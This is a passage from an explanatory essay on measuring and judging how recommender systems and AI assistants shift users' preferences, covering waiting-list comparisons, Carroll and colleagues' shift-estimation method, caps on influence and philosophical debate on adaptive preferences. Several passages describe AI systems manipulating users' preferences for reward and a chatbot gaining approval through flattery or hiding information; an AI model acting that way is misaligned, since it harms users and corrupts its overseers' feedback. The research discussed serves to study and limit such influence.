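where d is any suitable measure of distance. Adding up the differences between the subscribers' and the waiting list's final weights in the cross-evaluation gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The subscribers' approval doesn't affect this figure, but the figure can't show whether the change was welcome.

The waiting list can also help the operator interpret approval. Its members see their own first and last answers and say whether they are glad of the difference. If 70 per cent of them approve of their ordinary change over a year, 75 per cent approval among subscribers is very weak evidence that the service changed people in a way they would have wanted. Kanwal and Tran cite a likely reason for such high approval: people often value an option more once they have chosen it.

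The operator can also describe the typical subscriber's change to people on the waiting list and ask whether they would welcome it. Suppose 75 per cent of subscribers approve of the change, but only 30 per cent of waiting-list members whose first answers matched theirs say they would welcome it. The gap shows that approval grew as subscribers changed, either because they adapted or because they learned something.

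### Uninformed first answers

People's first answers can be uninformed in the same way as the judgements of unexposed people. In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, participants underestimated how much the chatbot would reduce their loneliness. Someone who says beforehand that they would hate to rely on a chatbot for company may be imagining something less helpful than what they later get.

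False beliefs can also shape preferences. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about education depended partly on mistaken ideas about learning, and changed when the researchers corrected those ideas. The operator could give a random part of the waiting list accurate information, such as a month of other subscribers' diaries and a few hours with the service. If the weight these people give to learning falls from 0.3 to 0.25, while the weight subscribers give it falls to 0.1, information explains about a quarter of the difference between subscribers and the rest of the waiting list. Slower learning could explain some of the remaining difference.

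### People who leave the panel

Departures can distort a panel's average preferences, as they do average ratings. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people joined mainly for documentaries and half of them leave, while only a tenth of the other 600 do. The documentary lovers' share of the panel falls from 40 per cent to 27 per cent. The paper on loneliness used data only from people who completed all seven days, so its results describe those who stayed.

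First interviews make it easier to correct for people leaving, because the operator knows what those people used to want. Giving each remaining documentary lover a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1.11 restores the original proportions. Kirk and colleagues made a similar adjustment, and their main results did not change. They had less to correct, since 91 per cent of those who began the conversations reached the end, and departures did not differ between versions of the chatbot.

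Reweighting assumes that the documentary lovers who left would have changed in the same way as those who stayed. But people may leave because their standards have not changed, which is another reason to keep surveying those who cancel.

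## Predicting preference shifts from interaction data

Holdouts, waiting lists and repeated interviews detect a change only after some people have used the new service. An operator could instead use records of what users saw and chose to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences, and reject it before launch. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their simulation, the recommender with the highest engagement also shifted users furthest from their initial preferences. Their method ranked that recommender below a safer one but badly underestimated the size of the shift. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the method to real users' data. The method also cannot detect lowered expectations, which need not affect what people choose.

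### From past choices to future preferences

For each user, the method uses the slates, which are the lists of items the recommender showed, and the item the user chose from each slate. A real platform can log both, but it cannot log preferences, so analysts have to infer them from the choices.

Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and the chosen item as a vector xₜ. The product xₜ·uₜ is the engagement value, which is high when the item suits what the user currently wants. They then assume a rule that links preferences to choices:

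P(choosing x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β x·u)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how consistently people choose what they value. If β is zero, they choose at random. Suppose a slate is 70 per cent short clips and 30 per cent documentaries, β is 2, and a subscriber values clips at 0 and documentaries at 0.5. The weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 for clips and 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for documentaries, so the subscriber chooses a documentary 54 per cent of the time. An analyst who sees the 54 per cent figure can work backwards to the value of 0.5.

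The prediction then takes four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the records. From a user's past slates and choices, it estimates their next preferences, and the rule converts these into a predicted choice from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made.
2. Give the network a user's history, and let the new recommender pick the next slate.
3. Draw a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, and add the slate and the choice to the history as if they had happened.
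4. Repeat this until the end of the period, run the whole simulation many times, and average the results.

In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues decided in advance how a click changes a user's interests. Here the network has to learn how preferences change in order to predict choices well. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) makes the same distinction between models that assume how preferences change and models that learn it from data.

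Users in the records may already have changed under the old recommender, and a forecast that starts from their current preferences would miss that change. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate users' initial preferences from their later choices, and a further one to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. This gives an estimate of θ\* for each individual, which a waiting list cannot provide. The estimate was generally less accurate than their others, partly because initial preferences are only one part of a person's state of mind.

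### Safe shifts

A predicted change still needs something to be compared with. Instead of defining bad changes, Carroll and colleagues list a few preference trajectories that designers are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts. They flag any recommender whose predicted trajectory differs greatly from these. They use two baselines:

- **Initial preferences.** Any departure from what the user wanted at the start counts. The researchers call this proposal very crude, since people often change for ordinary reasons.
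- **Natural preference shifts.** Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could consider everything in the catalogue and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers use the preferences they would expect under a recommender that shows a random selection.

The distance between the predicted trajectory and a safe one is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)]

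where E is the average over simulated futures, and xₜ is the item the user chooses under the new recommender. The first term values that item by the preferences the user has by then, and the second values the same item by the safe preferences. In the notation used earlier, this is close to Y(π₁, θ₁) − Y(π₁, θ\*), the extra satisfaction that comes from altered standards. D can overstate it, however, because a person with the safe preferences might have picked something better from the same slates.

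The measure can also serve as a penalty in training. The recommender's reward for each item then depends equally on the item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences, so an item that the user would enjoy only with altered preferences adds little reward.

### The simulated experiment

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and an item's value was highest when it pointed the same way as the user's preferences. All users' preferences started near 130° and gradually shifted toward more "convenient" ones, meaning those that would lead to more engagement with the feed the users expected to see. The researchers adapted this idea from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues.

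The researchers also designed two regions, around 80° and 270°, where users chose more consistently and a recommender could earn more engagement. The effect was much stronger at 270°. Under a random feed, preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards 80°. Recommenders optimised for engagement pushed them towards 270° instead.

The records contained 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 held out to check the results. On the held-out trajectories, the network estimated preferences nearly as well as a benchmark that used the true rules of preference change.

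To test the distance measure separately from the network, the researchers then trained recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with the true rules. A short-sighted recommender maximised immediate engagement, while one trained by reinforcement learning maximised the total over a long horizon. Each also had a penalised version. The scores are totals for the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 trajectories:

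| Recommender | By the preferences it induced | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised short-sighted | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A company that ranked these recommenders by engagement alone would choose unpenalised reinforcement learning, and an ordinary A/B test would favour it too. It scored 7.49 on engagement, but the items users chose scored about zero (−0.08) by their initial preferences and below zero by their natural preferences. The difference between the engagement and initial-preference scores is 7.57, so the change in users accounts for the entire engagement score.

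The short-sighted recommender also changed people's preferences. Its distance from the initial preferences is 3.72, or about two-thirds of its score. This agrees with the earlier simulations, in which feedback loops shifted interests without any planning.

Penalised reinforcement learning scored far higher when judged by initial and natural preferences, but lowest on engagement. Its engagement score of 5.28 is 30 per cent below 7.49, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few companies would accept without a strong reason. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so their high sum shows that training can steer a recommender towards the chosen baselines, but it is not independent evidence that the users were better off.

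Unlike a true distance, D can also be negative. For penalised reinforcement learning, the distance from the initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, because the items suited users' old preferences better than their new ones. D can also be zero after a large change in preferences. This happens if a user's preferences move from 60° to 120° while they keep choosing items at 90°, because the items are 30° away both before and after. An operator should therefore look at the predicted preferences as well as D.

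### How much the network missed

Outside a simulation, an operator would have only the network's estimates. For unpenalised reinforcement learning, these compare with the true scores as follows:

| | True score | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences it induced | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| By natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Distance from initial preferences | 7.57 | 4.30 |
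| Distance from natural preferences | 8.58 | 3.53 |

The network detected 57 per cent of the distance from the initial preferences and 41 per cent of the distance from the natural ones. It still ranked the two reinforcement-learning recommenders correctly, with estimated sums of 8.91 for the unpenalised version and 14.87 for the penalised one. Carroll and colleagues emphasise this agreement, which would be enough for choosing between the two but not for deciding whether either was safe. Using these estimates, an operator who rejected anything more than 5 points from the natural baseline would have approved a recommender whose true distance was 8.58.

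The error grew when the researchers also trained the unpenalised recommender on the network's simulated users, as a real company might have to. The network estimated the recommender's sum at 7.17, more than double the true value of 3.36.

The training records may explain much of the error. In half of them, the recommender picked at random among slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mixture of all kinds 80 per cent of the time. The training data therefore included no users whose recommender kept pushing them in one profitable direction. Real platforms, by contrast, have plenty of records from optimised feeds and very few from random ones, so they might find the natural baseline harder to estimate than the effect of a new recommender.

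### What choices leave out

The method depends on the assumed choice rule because different preferences can lead to the same choices. Suppose the subscriber who chose documentaries 54 per cent of the time now chooses them 30 per cent of the time from the same slates. With β fixed at 2, the rule implies that they no longer prefer documentaries. But a subscriber who still preferred documentaries would choose the same way if they had started clicking at random, so that β had fallen to zero.

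Carroll and colleagues found that the estimates stayed close to the benchmark with a moderately wrong rule but got worse with larger errors. Wrong rules also predicted choices less accurately, so a company could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. This comparison would not separate the two explanations in the example, since both predict the same choices.

Some people also choose strategically. Users in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model turn down content to stop their opinions from drifting, and the rule would count each refusal as dislike. It would make the opposite error with Shirali's impulsive viewers, counting a clip they could not resist as one they valued.

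Companies can test a choice rule by randomly varying which items they recommend. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of others. Researchers can then check whether a model correctly predicts how viewing changes. Correct predictions can support the rule as a description of behaviour, but people may still watch things they would rather not want.

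Fallen expectations are a more basic problem. If a subscriber comes to expect less and every item on the slate seems 2 points better, the rule multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the predicted choices do not change. In the invented opening example, the method could detect the users whose tastes had changed but not those whose expectations had fallen. The simulated users also had to choose something from every slate and could not leave. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to choose nothing, which would help because people who expect less should skip less often.

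### Whether a random feed is natural

What a random feed shows still depends on the catalogue. If nine-tenths of a video service's catalogue is short clips, about nine-tenths of a random feed will be too, and a year of watching it could reduce users' patience with documentaries. The preferences that Carroll and colleagues call natural would then include a change caused by whoever filled the catalogue.

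Random videos also hold people's attention poorly. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from a short-video platform that sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. They compared the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos under both conditions. On average, people watched 13 per cent of a video's length when the platform inserted it at random and 34 per cent when the recommender chose it. Real users might well abandon a feed of only random videos, an option the simulated users did not have.

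These logs could help train a network, but they do not show how tastes develop on a random feed, because the random videos appeared one at a time within an ordinary feed. The platform also drew them from a pool of 7,583 videos after filtering out spam such as advertisements, so people had already limited which videos could be selected at random.

Operators that keep holdout groups have a better baseline than a simulated random feed. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) points out that companies rarely use holdback data, their records of what people do without a recommendation, to model the effects of recommendations.

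Whichever baseline the operator uses, the method will flag some changes that people would welcome. A subscriber who comes to love silent film has moved away from their initial preferences and from those they would have on a random feed, which would rarely show silent films. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. This matters less when distance from the baseline only triggers a review, because a reviewer can approve the change. A penalty in training discourages the change before anyone has reviewed it, so subscribers miss things they might have come to enjoy.

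### Attempts with real and simulated users

The closest study of real data, *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), examined Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to see whether it had become harder for readers to change their preferences. It uses a different measure, Barrier-to-Exit, which adds up the interest a reader's ratings still show in a category while that interest goes from unusually high to unusually low. A reader has a high barrier if they have to rate many more thrillers before their ratings show that they have lost interest in the genre.

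Among 50,626 readers with such a change, the barrier grew significantly over the 20 years, even after Rystrøm adjusted for how many books each person rated. But the data contain people's ratings, not what Amazon showed them, and include no comparison group without recommendations. The measure also leaves out everyone who never changed, including any readers whom the recommendations kept from changing. Rystrøm cautions that the sample is biased and that the measure may not capture how hard it is to change preferences.

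Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books, introduced recommendations in 2011, and the variety of genres in readers' activity gradually fell after 2012. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) reports this pattern from the site's logs but attributes the overall trends to broader developments, such as a growing catalogue, and found no specific problem that could be traced to the recommender.

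Other researchers still rely on simulated users. *SimUSER* (2025) used a language model to simulate 50 users who saw only action and horror films. The simulated users came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and generally rated very different genres lower. The paper calls for further validation. The model's training data may have included the idea that repeated exposure increases liking, so its behaviour is weak evidence about real viewers.

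Forecasting is also difficult on a live service because the recommender keeps learning from users' responses. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and engagement remained higher for several weeks after the promotion ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, learned from their response to the clips, and changed their feeds.

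A forecast that treats the new recommender as fixed would miss this kind of change, because a month after launch users may face a different program from the one the operator tested. The network could also infer a preference shift that didn't happen. If earlier records contained few celebrity videos, a sudden interest in them would look like a shift, even if those users would have enjoyed such videos all along.

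### Capping the amount and speed of change

A penalty lets a recommender trade a large change in users for enough engagement. Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits instead. They cap Δ(t), the gap between average preferences with the system and under a comparison policy, in two ways:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step

B is a budget for the total influence over the whole period. The second limit is meant to control how quickly preferences move, but Δ(t) is the whole gap at time t and not the change since the previous step. The difference matters in this invented example with 12 monthly checks:

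| | Gap in month 1 | Gap in month 12 | Largest rise in one month | Sum of the 12 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| Gradual change | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3.9 |

If δₘₐₓ is 0.30, the sudden change passes even though it all happened in the first month, while the gradual change fails even though it never exceeded 0.05 in a month. To limit speed, the operator would have to cap how much preferences move relative to the baseline between consecutive checks. The total also depends on how often the operator checks, because it counts a lasting change again each time. With 52 weekly checks, the sudden change would add up to 15.6 instead of 3.6, so a value of B is meaningful only with a fixed schedule.

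Averages can also hide change. If half the subscribers give learning 0.3 more weight than they otherwise would and the other half give it 0.3 less, the average is unaffected and Δ(t) is zero. Averaging the absolute size of each person's gap would give 0.3. This requires an estimate of each person's θ\*, which Carroll and colleagues, for example, try to estimate from later choices.

Before choosing the caps, the operator has to decide how to represent preferences, how to measure the distance between them, and what to compare the system with. Kanwal and Tran leave these decisions open. For many services, the comparison might be minimal intervention, but for a teaching assistant they suggest the influence of a human tutor, who is supposed to change students. They also warn that comparing with no intervention is inadequate for someone already heading for harm, such as addiction, because helping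 that person would use up the budget.

Ordinary changes in preferences could provide a scale for judging the service's effect. In the cross-evaluation example, the waiting list's weights moved by a total of 0.2 over the year, while subscribers ended up 0.6 away from the waiting list, so the service moved people three times as far as they would ordinarily move in a year. This comparison shows how unusual the change was, but the operator still has to decide what size of change is unacceptable.

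The caps also have to allow for prediction errors. If a network detects only 41 per cent of the true distance, as it did for the natural baseline in the simulation, an operator who wants to keep the true distance below 5 points has to reject anything with an estimate above about 2. The operator of a real service would not know that percentage, because nobody can observe users' true preferences.

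## When a detected change in preferences counts as harm

The methods described above can show that a service changed its users, but they would also flag a good school, successful therapy or a friend who taught someone to love opera. To call a change harmful, we need a standard by which the person is worse off, and the obvious standards conflict. Researchers who compared eight ways of writing such a standard into an AI system's objective found a serious fault in each. Philosophers dispute whether adaptation is bad in itself, and on some theories of welfare a contented user has lost nothing. Operators can make more progress by measuring how the change came about and what people can no longer do.

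Suppose the waiting-list trial had been about an evening class in film history instead of a video service. After a year, the students enjoy slow films that used to bore them, and most people would call the class a success. Yet long-standing students rate the class much higher than new ones, so δ is large. People still on the waiting list say they would hate to spend their evenings that way, and a forecast flags the class for moving students far from their initial preferences.

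### Whose standards decide

In the cross-evaluation example, the assessment of the diaries depends heavily on who judges them. Subscribers' evenings became easier over the year but offered less learning and variety. The table below scores these evenings with four sets of weights. The last row assumes that accurate information about the service leads people on the waiting list to move 0.05 of their weight from learning to ease.

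| Whose weights | Evenings before joining | Evenings a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers before joining | 6.1 | 5.1 | −1.0 |
| Subscribers a year later | 5.4 | 7.4 | +2.0 |
| Waiting list a year later | 5.9 | 5.7 | −0.2 |
| Waiting list a year later, with information | 5.8 | 6.0 | +0.2 |

The case for trusting the earlier self is strongest when people foresee a danger and try to guard against it. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If her earlier request has no authority over her later one, she cannot bind herself at all. But the earlier preferences may be the ones that need to change. The same paper describes Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy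 chatbot learns his preferences. A chatbot that kept to those preferences might encourage the patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them.

A person's present preferences deserve weight because the present self has to live with the result, and because overruling contented adults is disrespectful and risky. However, Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, whose assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

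One refinement is to ask what people want to want. Brown adopts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, and gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but wishes she were a painter. This standard can expose compulsive use. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. But a service that changes what people want may also change what they want to want, as upbringing did for the obedient wife in Colburn's example.

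The definition of induced contentment uses θ\*, the standards of an unexposed counterpart, because this separates the service's influence from the ordinary effects of a year passing. But the counterpart may misjudge what they are missing, as the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh did before the government programme arrived.

Better information might correct such mistakes. Carroll and colleagues discuss a philosophical tradition in which the right judge is an ideal observer, someone fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. Nobody can reach that state, and Roderick Firth's version even requires omniscience. A perfectly informed self might also be a poor guide to what suits the actual person, because someone who knew the ending of every thriller would have no reason to watch one. It would be better to ask what the informed self would want for the uninformed one, but an operator can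 only approximate the answer by giving people more information.

The last option is a list of goods that matter whether or not a person wants them. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, the things a person should be able to do and be, includes bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and play. It explains why Jayamma's low pay and lack of prospects at the brick kiln were bad for her even though she did not protest. Serene Khader's related account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is perfectionist: it rests on a view of what makes a human life go well. Roughly, Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones.

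A list of what people need is most convincing as a test of harm when the deprivation is severe. No plausible list includes long documentaries, so to show that a user was harmed by giving them up, the operator would have to argue that this damaged something more general, such as the ability to learn. Whoever writes the list can also be wrong about what a particular person needs.

### Eight objectives for a system that can change its users

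Carroll and colleagues asked whether a designer could avoid these problems by choosing the right formula. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best by every set of standards the user could come to hold. In such a situation, a designer has to decide which standards will score each step. They compared eight options:

| Objective | How it scores or limits the system | Main weakness |
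|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the user's standards at each step | Rewards changing users so that they score later steps higher |
| Final reward | By the user's standards at the end | Ignores everything the user thought before changing |
| Initial reward | By the user's standards at the start | Can lock those standards in |
| Natural shifts reward | By the standards the user would probably have had at each step without the system | Gives up on helping users improve beyond that path |
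| Constrained real-time reward | By current standards, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | By current standards, one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of standards that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | By every set of standards the user could reach | Often permits only inaction |

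Influence can shape how people later judge it, which is a problem for final reward because the argument for that objective is that people judge best in hindsight. In Bob's case, a program can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob scores the first act of influence at −100, but under final reward the changed Bob scores it at +100, so influencing him raises the program's reward even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then gain by persuading its judges through flattery or by hiding information.

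Initial reward seems safer because it gives the program no credit for making Bob want something new. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the program learns his preferences, the best policy under this reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he drifts back to his natural state, to influence him again against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not free him, because while he is locked in, he will say he wants to stay as he is.

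The same objective can also push people away from the standards it is meant to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it until an AI assistant motivates him, and once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. His initial standards still favor encouraging him forever, so the assistant changes what he wants and makes him miserable for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

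ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, tries to do without a choice between selves. The letters UD stand for "unambiguously desirable". A policy π meets this condition if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the user could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total score by standards θ. Among the policies that qualify, the designer picks one that nobody could improve for one set of standards without making it worse for another. Such a system may influence people, but only in ways that all their possible selves accept. In Bob's case, the original Bob rejects any influence, so the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing. The video service would fail too, since subscribers' evenings lost a full point by their original weights, however much they gained by the new ones. An evening class would fail if even one reachable self preferred to have stayed at home.

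Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows all the user's possible standards and how these change. The problem is harder for a real designer, who would know much less.

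Another example suggests that no formula based only on the scores and the effects of each action could be right in every case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she does not want nudges. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories, so such a formula must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would side with the original Bob but with the changed Diana.

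The description arguably leaves out what matters, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete, but doubt that designers could write down everything relevant for a system that deals with hobbies, politics and travel at once. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

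### Whether adaptation itself is the problem

People often adapt their preferences in ordinary life, and Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of the preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who gives up a ballet career after an injury and comes to love teaching has adapted, and it would be odd to call this a defect. Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal to separate worthy preferences from unworthy ones. This works well for the injured dancer but is less useful for detecting induced contentment, because the appraisal may have changed along with the preference.

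Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. For example, two subscribers might watch nothing but short clips and have no other interests. One used to love languages and lost interest through the service, while the other never cared for them. If a life without learning is bad for the first, it seems equally bad for the second, regardless of how their preferences formed. If such a life is fine for the second, anyone who thinks it is bad for the first has to explain why.

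Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that there is no consensus about what makes adaptive preferences problematic, but offers an answer to Dorsey. Eftekhari argues that some adaptive preferences, but not all, are irrational because they rest on an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons that support the new preference. For example, a subscriber might once have called a documentary "boring" because it taught them nothing, and now call it boring because it lasts longer than two minutes. The word stays the same, so the old reason still seems to apply. Interviewers could look for such cases by asking people what they mean by their reasons, as researchers do when they study reconceptualisation.

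Even if Dorsey's argument is right, the detection methods are still useful. A subscriber's satisfaction is normally evidence that the service is good for them. That evidence is weaker if the service produced the satisfaction by changing the subscriber's standards, much as a reference is weaker if the candidate wrote it. Detecting such a change does not by itself show harm, but it means the operator needs other evidence of harm or benefit.

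### When outsiders overrule contented people

Dismissing people's contentment can also wrong them. Disabled people often report that their lives go well, and others often refuse to believe them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, whose work on the subject began with *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), argues that accounts like Nussbaum's would wrongly discount many physically disabled people's preferences as adaptive. On Barnes's view, a physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. Injustice and inaccessible surroundings cause much of the harm that outsiders attribute to the disability.

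Reynolds and Timpe, in *Disability and Social Epistemology*, connect the regular failure to take disabled people's testimony seriously with debates about epistemic injustice, the wrong of not giving people due credit as sources of knowledge. If others explain away a person's reports of a good life as adaptation, nothing the person says can count as evidence that their life is good. Some philosophers reply that respect for testimony has limits, because a person may know best whether they value their life as it is but find it harder to know how it compares with a life they have not lived.

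Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that both main accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, rule out blanket claims that disabled people's assessments of their own lives are distorted. An operator should be equally wary of concluding from a shift in users' average standards that all its satisfied users are deluded.

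Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, argues that the term "adaptive preference" conflates preferences that are unreliable guides to the person's own good with preferences that are unreliable guides to just policy. Only the first kind are irrational. In another article, Begon argues that we can therefore set some preferences aside when working out what people are entitled to, without questioning anyone's rationality. Jayamma may have been sensible not to spend her energy on resentment, but her acceptance of lower pay was no reason to pay her less. Similarly, subscribers may be right that they enjoy their evenings, even if their contentment is poor evidence of what the company owes them.

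The comparison between disabled people and subscribers is limited because a ranking program keeps whatever raises its score, while disabilities are not selected for the approval they produce. Subscribers' approval therefore warrants a suspicion that disabled people's testimony does not. That suspicion is about the program, though, and is no reason to stop asking subscribers.

### If people are content, what have they lost?

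Some theories of welfare imply that induced contentment is harmless or even good. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. In the opening example, the dashboard score rose from 6 to 7. Suppose that these ratings measure pleasure accurately. If expectations fell, subscribers with those lower expectations would have got 8 from the January service. A hedonist can therefore criticise the operator for making the service worse, but has to credit it with two points for making people less demanding. If tastes changed, subscribers with the new tastes would get only 5 from the January service, so the hedonist has no complaint unless getting that pleasure harms their sleep, friendships or future happiness.

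The preference-satisfaction theory, which defines welfare as getting what one wants, gives a similar result if only current wants count. Subscribers want short clips and get them. One could also count the wishes they had in January, including the wish not to end up watching like this. But if old wishes still count, an adult who wanted to be an astronaut at seven is worse off for becoming a contented accountant, which few people believe.

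In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), the philosopher Christoph Fehige argues instead that a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference at all, and that only frustrated preferences make things worse. He writes that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". He is discussing whether it is good to create new people with satisfied wants, but the principle also applies to creating new wants in existing people.

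Suppose a subscriber has ten wants in January, of which the service satisfies six and frustrates four. By December they have dropped the four frustrated wants and acquired five new ones for clips, all of which the service satisfies:

| | January | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied wants | 6 | 11 | +5 |
| Frustrated wants | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Welfare, counting satisfied minus frustrated | 2 | 11 | +9 |
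| Welfare, counting only frustration | −4 | 0 | +4 |

Fehige's principle removes the five points the operator would claim for creating wants and satisfying them. It leaves the four points gained when the subscriber stopped wanting what they could not get, because it gives as much credit for extinguishing those wants as for satisfying them. The principle is therefore a good objection when an operator claims credit for creating wants, but it doesn't help when the operator has lowered people's expectations.

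The principle is controversial for other reasons. Taken alone, it implies that a life with a thousand satisfied wants and one frustrated want is worse than no life. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, points to critiques by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug as the most interesting.

Anyone who objects to lowered expectations has to reject the idea that users' current feelings or wants determine whether the change is bad. The objection can instead appeal to θ\*, to what users would want if they were informed, to goods that matter whatever people want, or to a wrong in how the operator treated its users.

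### Recommenders without a theory of welfare

Companies usually defend recommenders by saying that they learn what people prefer and help them find it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this is an argument about welfare, because it assumes that satisfying preferences makes people better off. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and so no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. Most research instead alludes to old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined.

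The defence infers preference from choice and welfare from preference, and either inference can fail. Brown illustrates the first failure with a user who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds. The user may like such videos, or may have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time. They may have watched it because they hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. A recommender that learns only from behaviour cannot tell these cases apart. The second inference fails whenever people want what is bad for them, and it becomes circular if the recommender helped to produce the preference.

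If Khosrowi and Beck are right, an operator that finds a preference shift cannot conclude from users getting more of what they now want that they are better off, since it never had a reason to treat its estimate of what they want as a measure of welfare. Their criticism does not show that recommenders make people worse off. They propose a research programme across several disciplines to supply the missing theory linking such estimates to welfare.

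*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) tries to build welfare into recommendations for outings, which take travel time whether or not people enjoy them. It warns that a system that ranks options by past choices inherits the biases in those choices and may amplify them. It proposes that a recommender first estimate whether the user would be better off on balance for following a suggestion. If this is doubtful or unlikely, the recommender should let the user choose unprompted or suggest something less likely to disappoint. A video service could do the same by not playing the next clip automatically unless the program predicts that the viewer will be glad of it. The estimate still depends on someone's standards for what counts as better off, so a recommender that had already changed its users' preferences could pass its own check.

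### How the change came about

Process tests assess how the influence worked rather than whether the result is good. According to Brown, one group of scholars defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities and steers them towards the manipulator's ends. These scholars cite a leaked Facebook strategy document about monitoring posts and activity to work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Based on their definition, an operator could ask whether the influence was open, whether people could resist it, and whether the operator profited from it.

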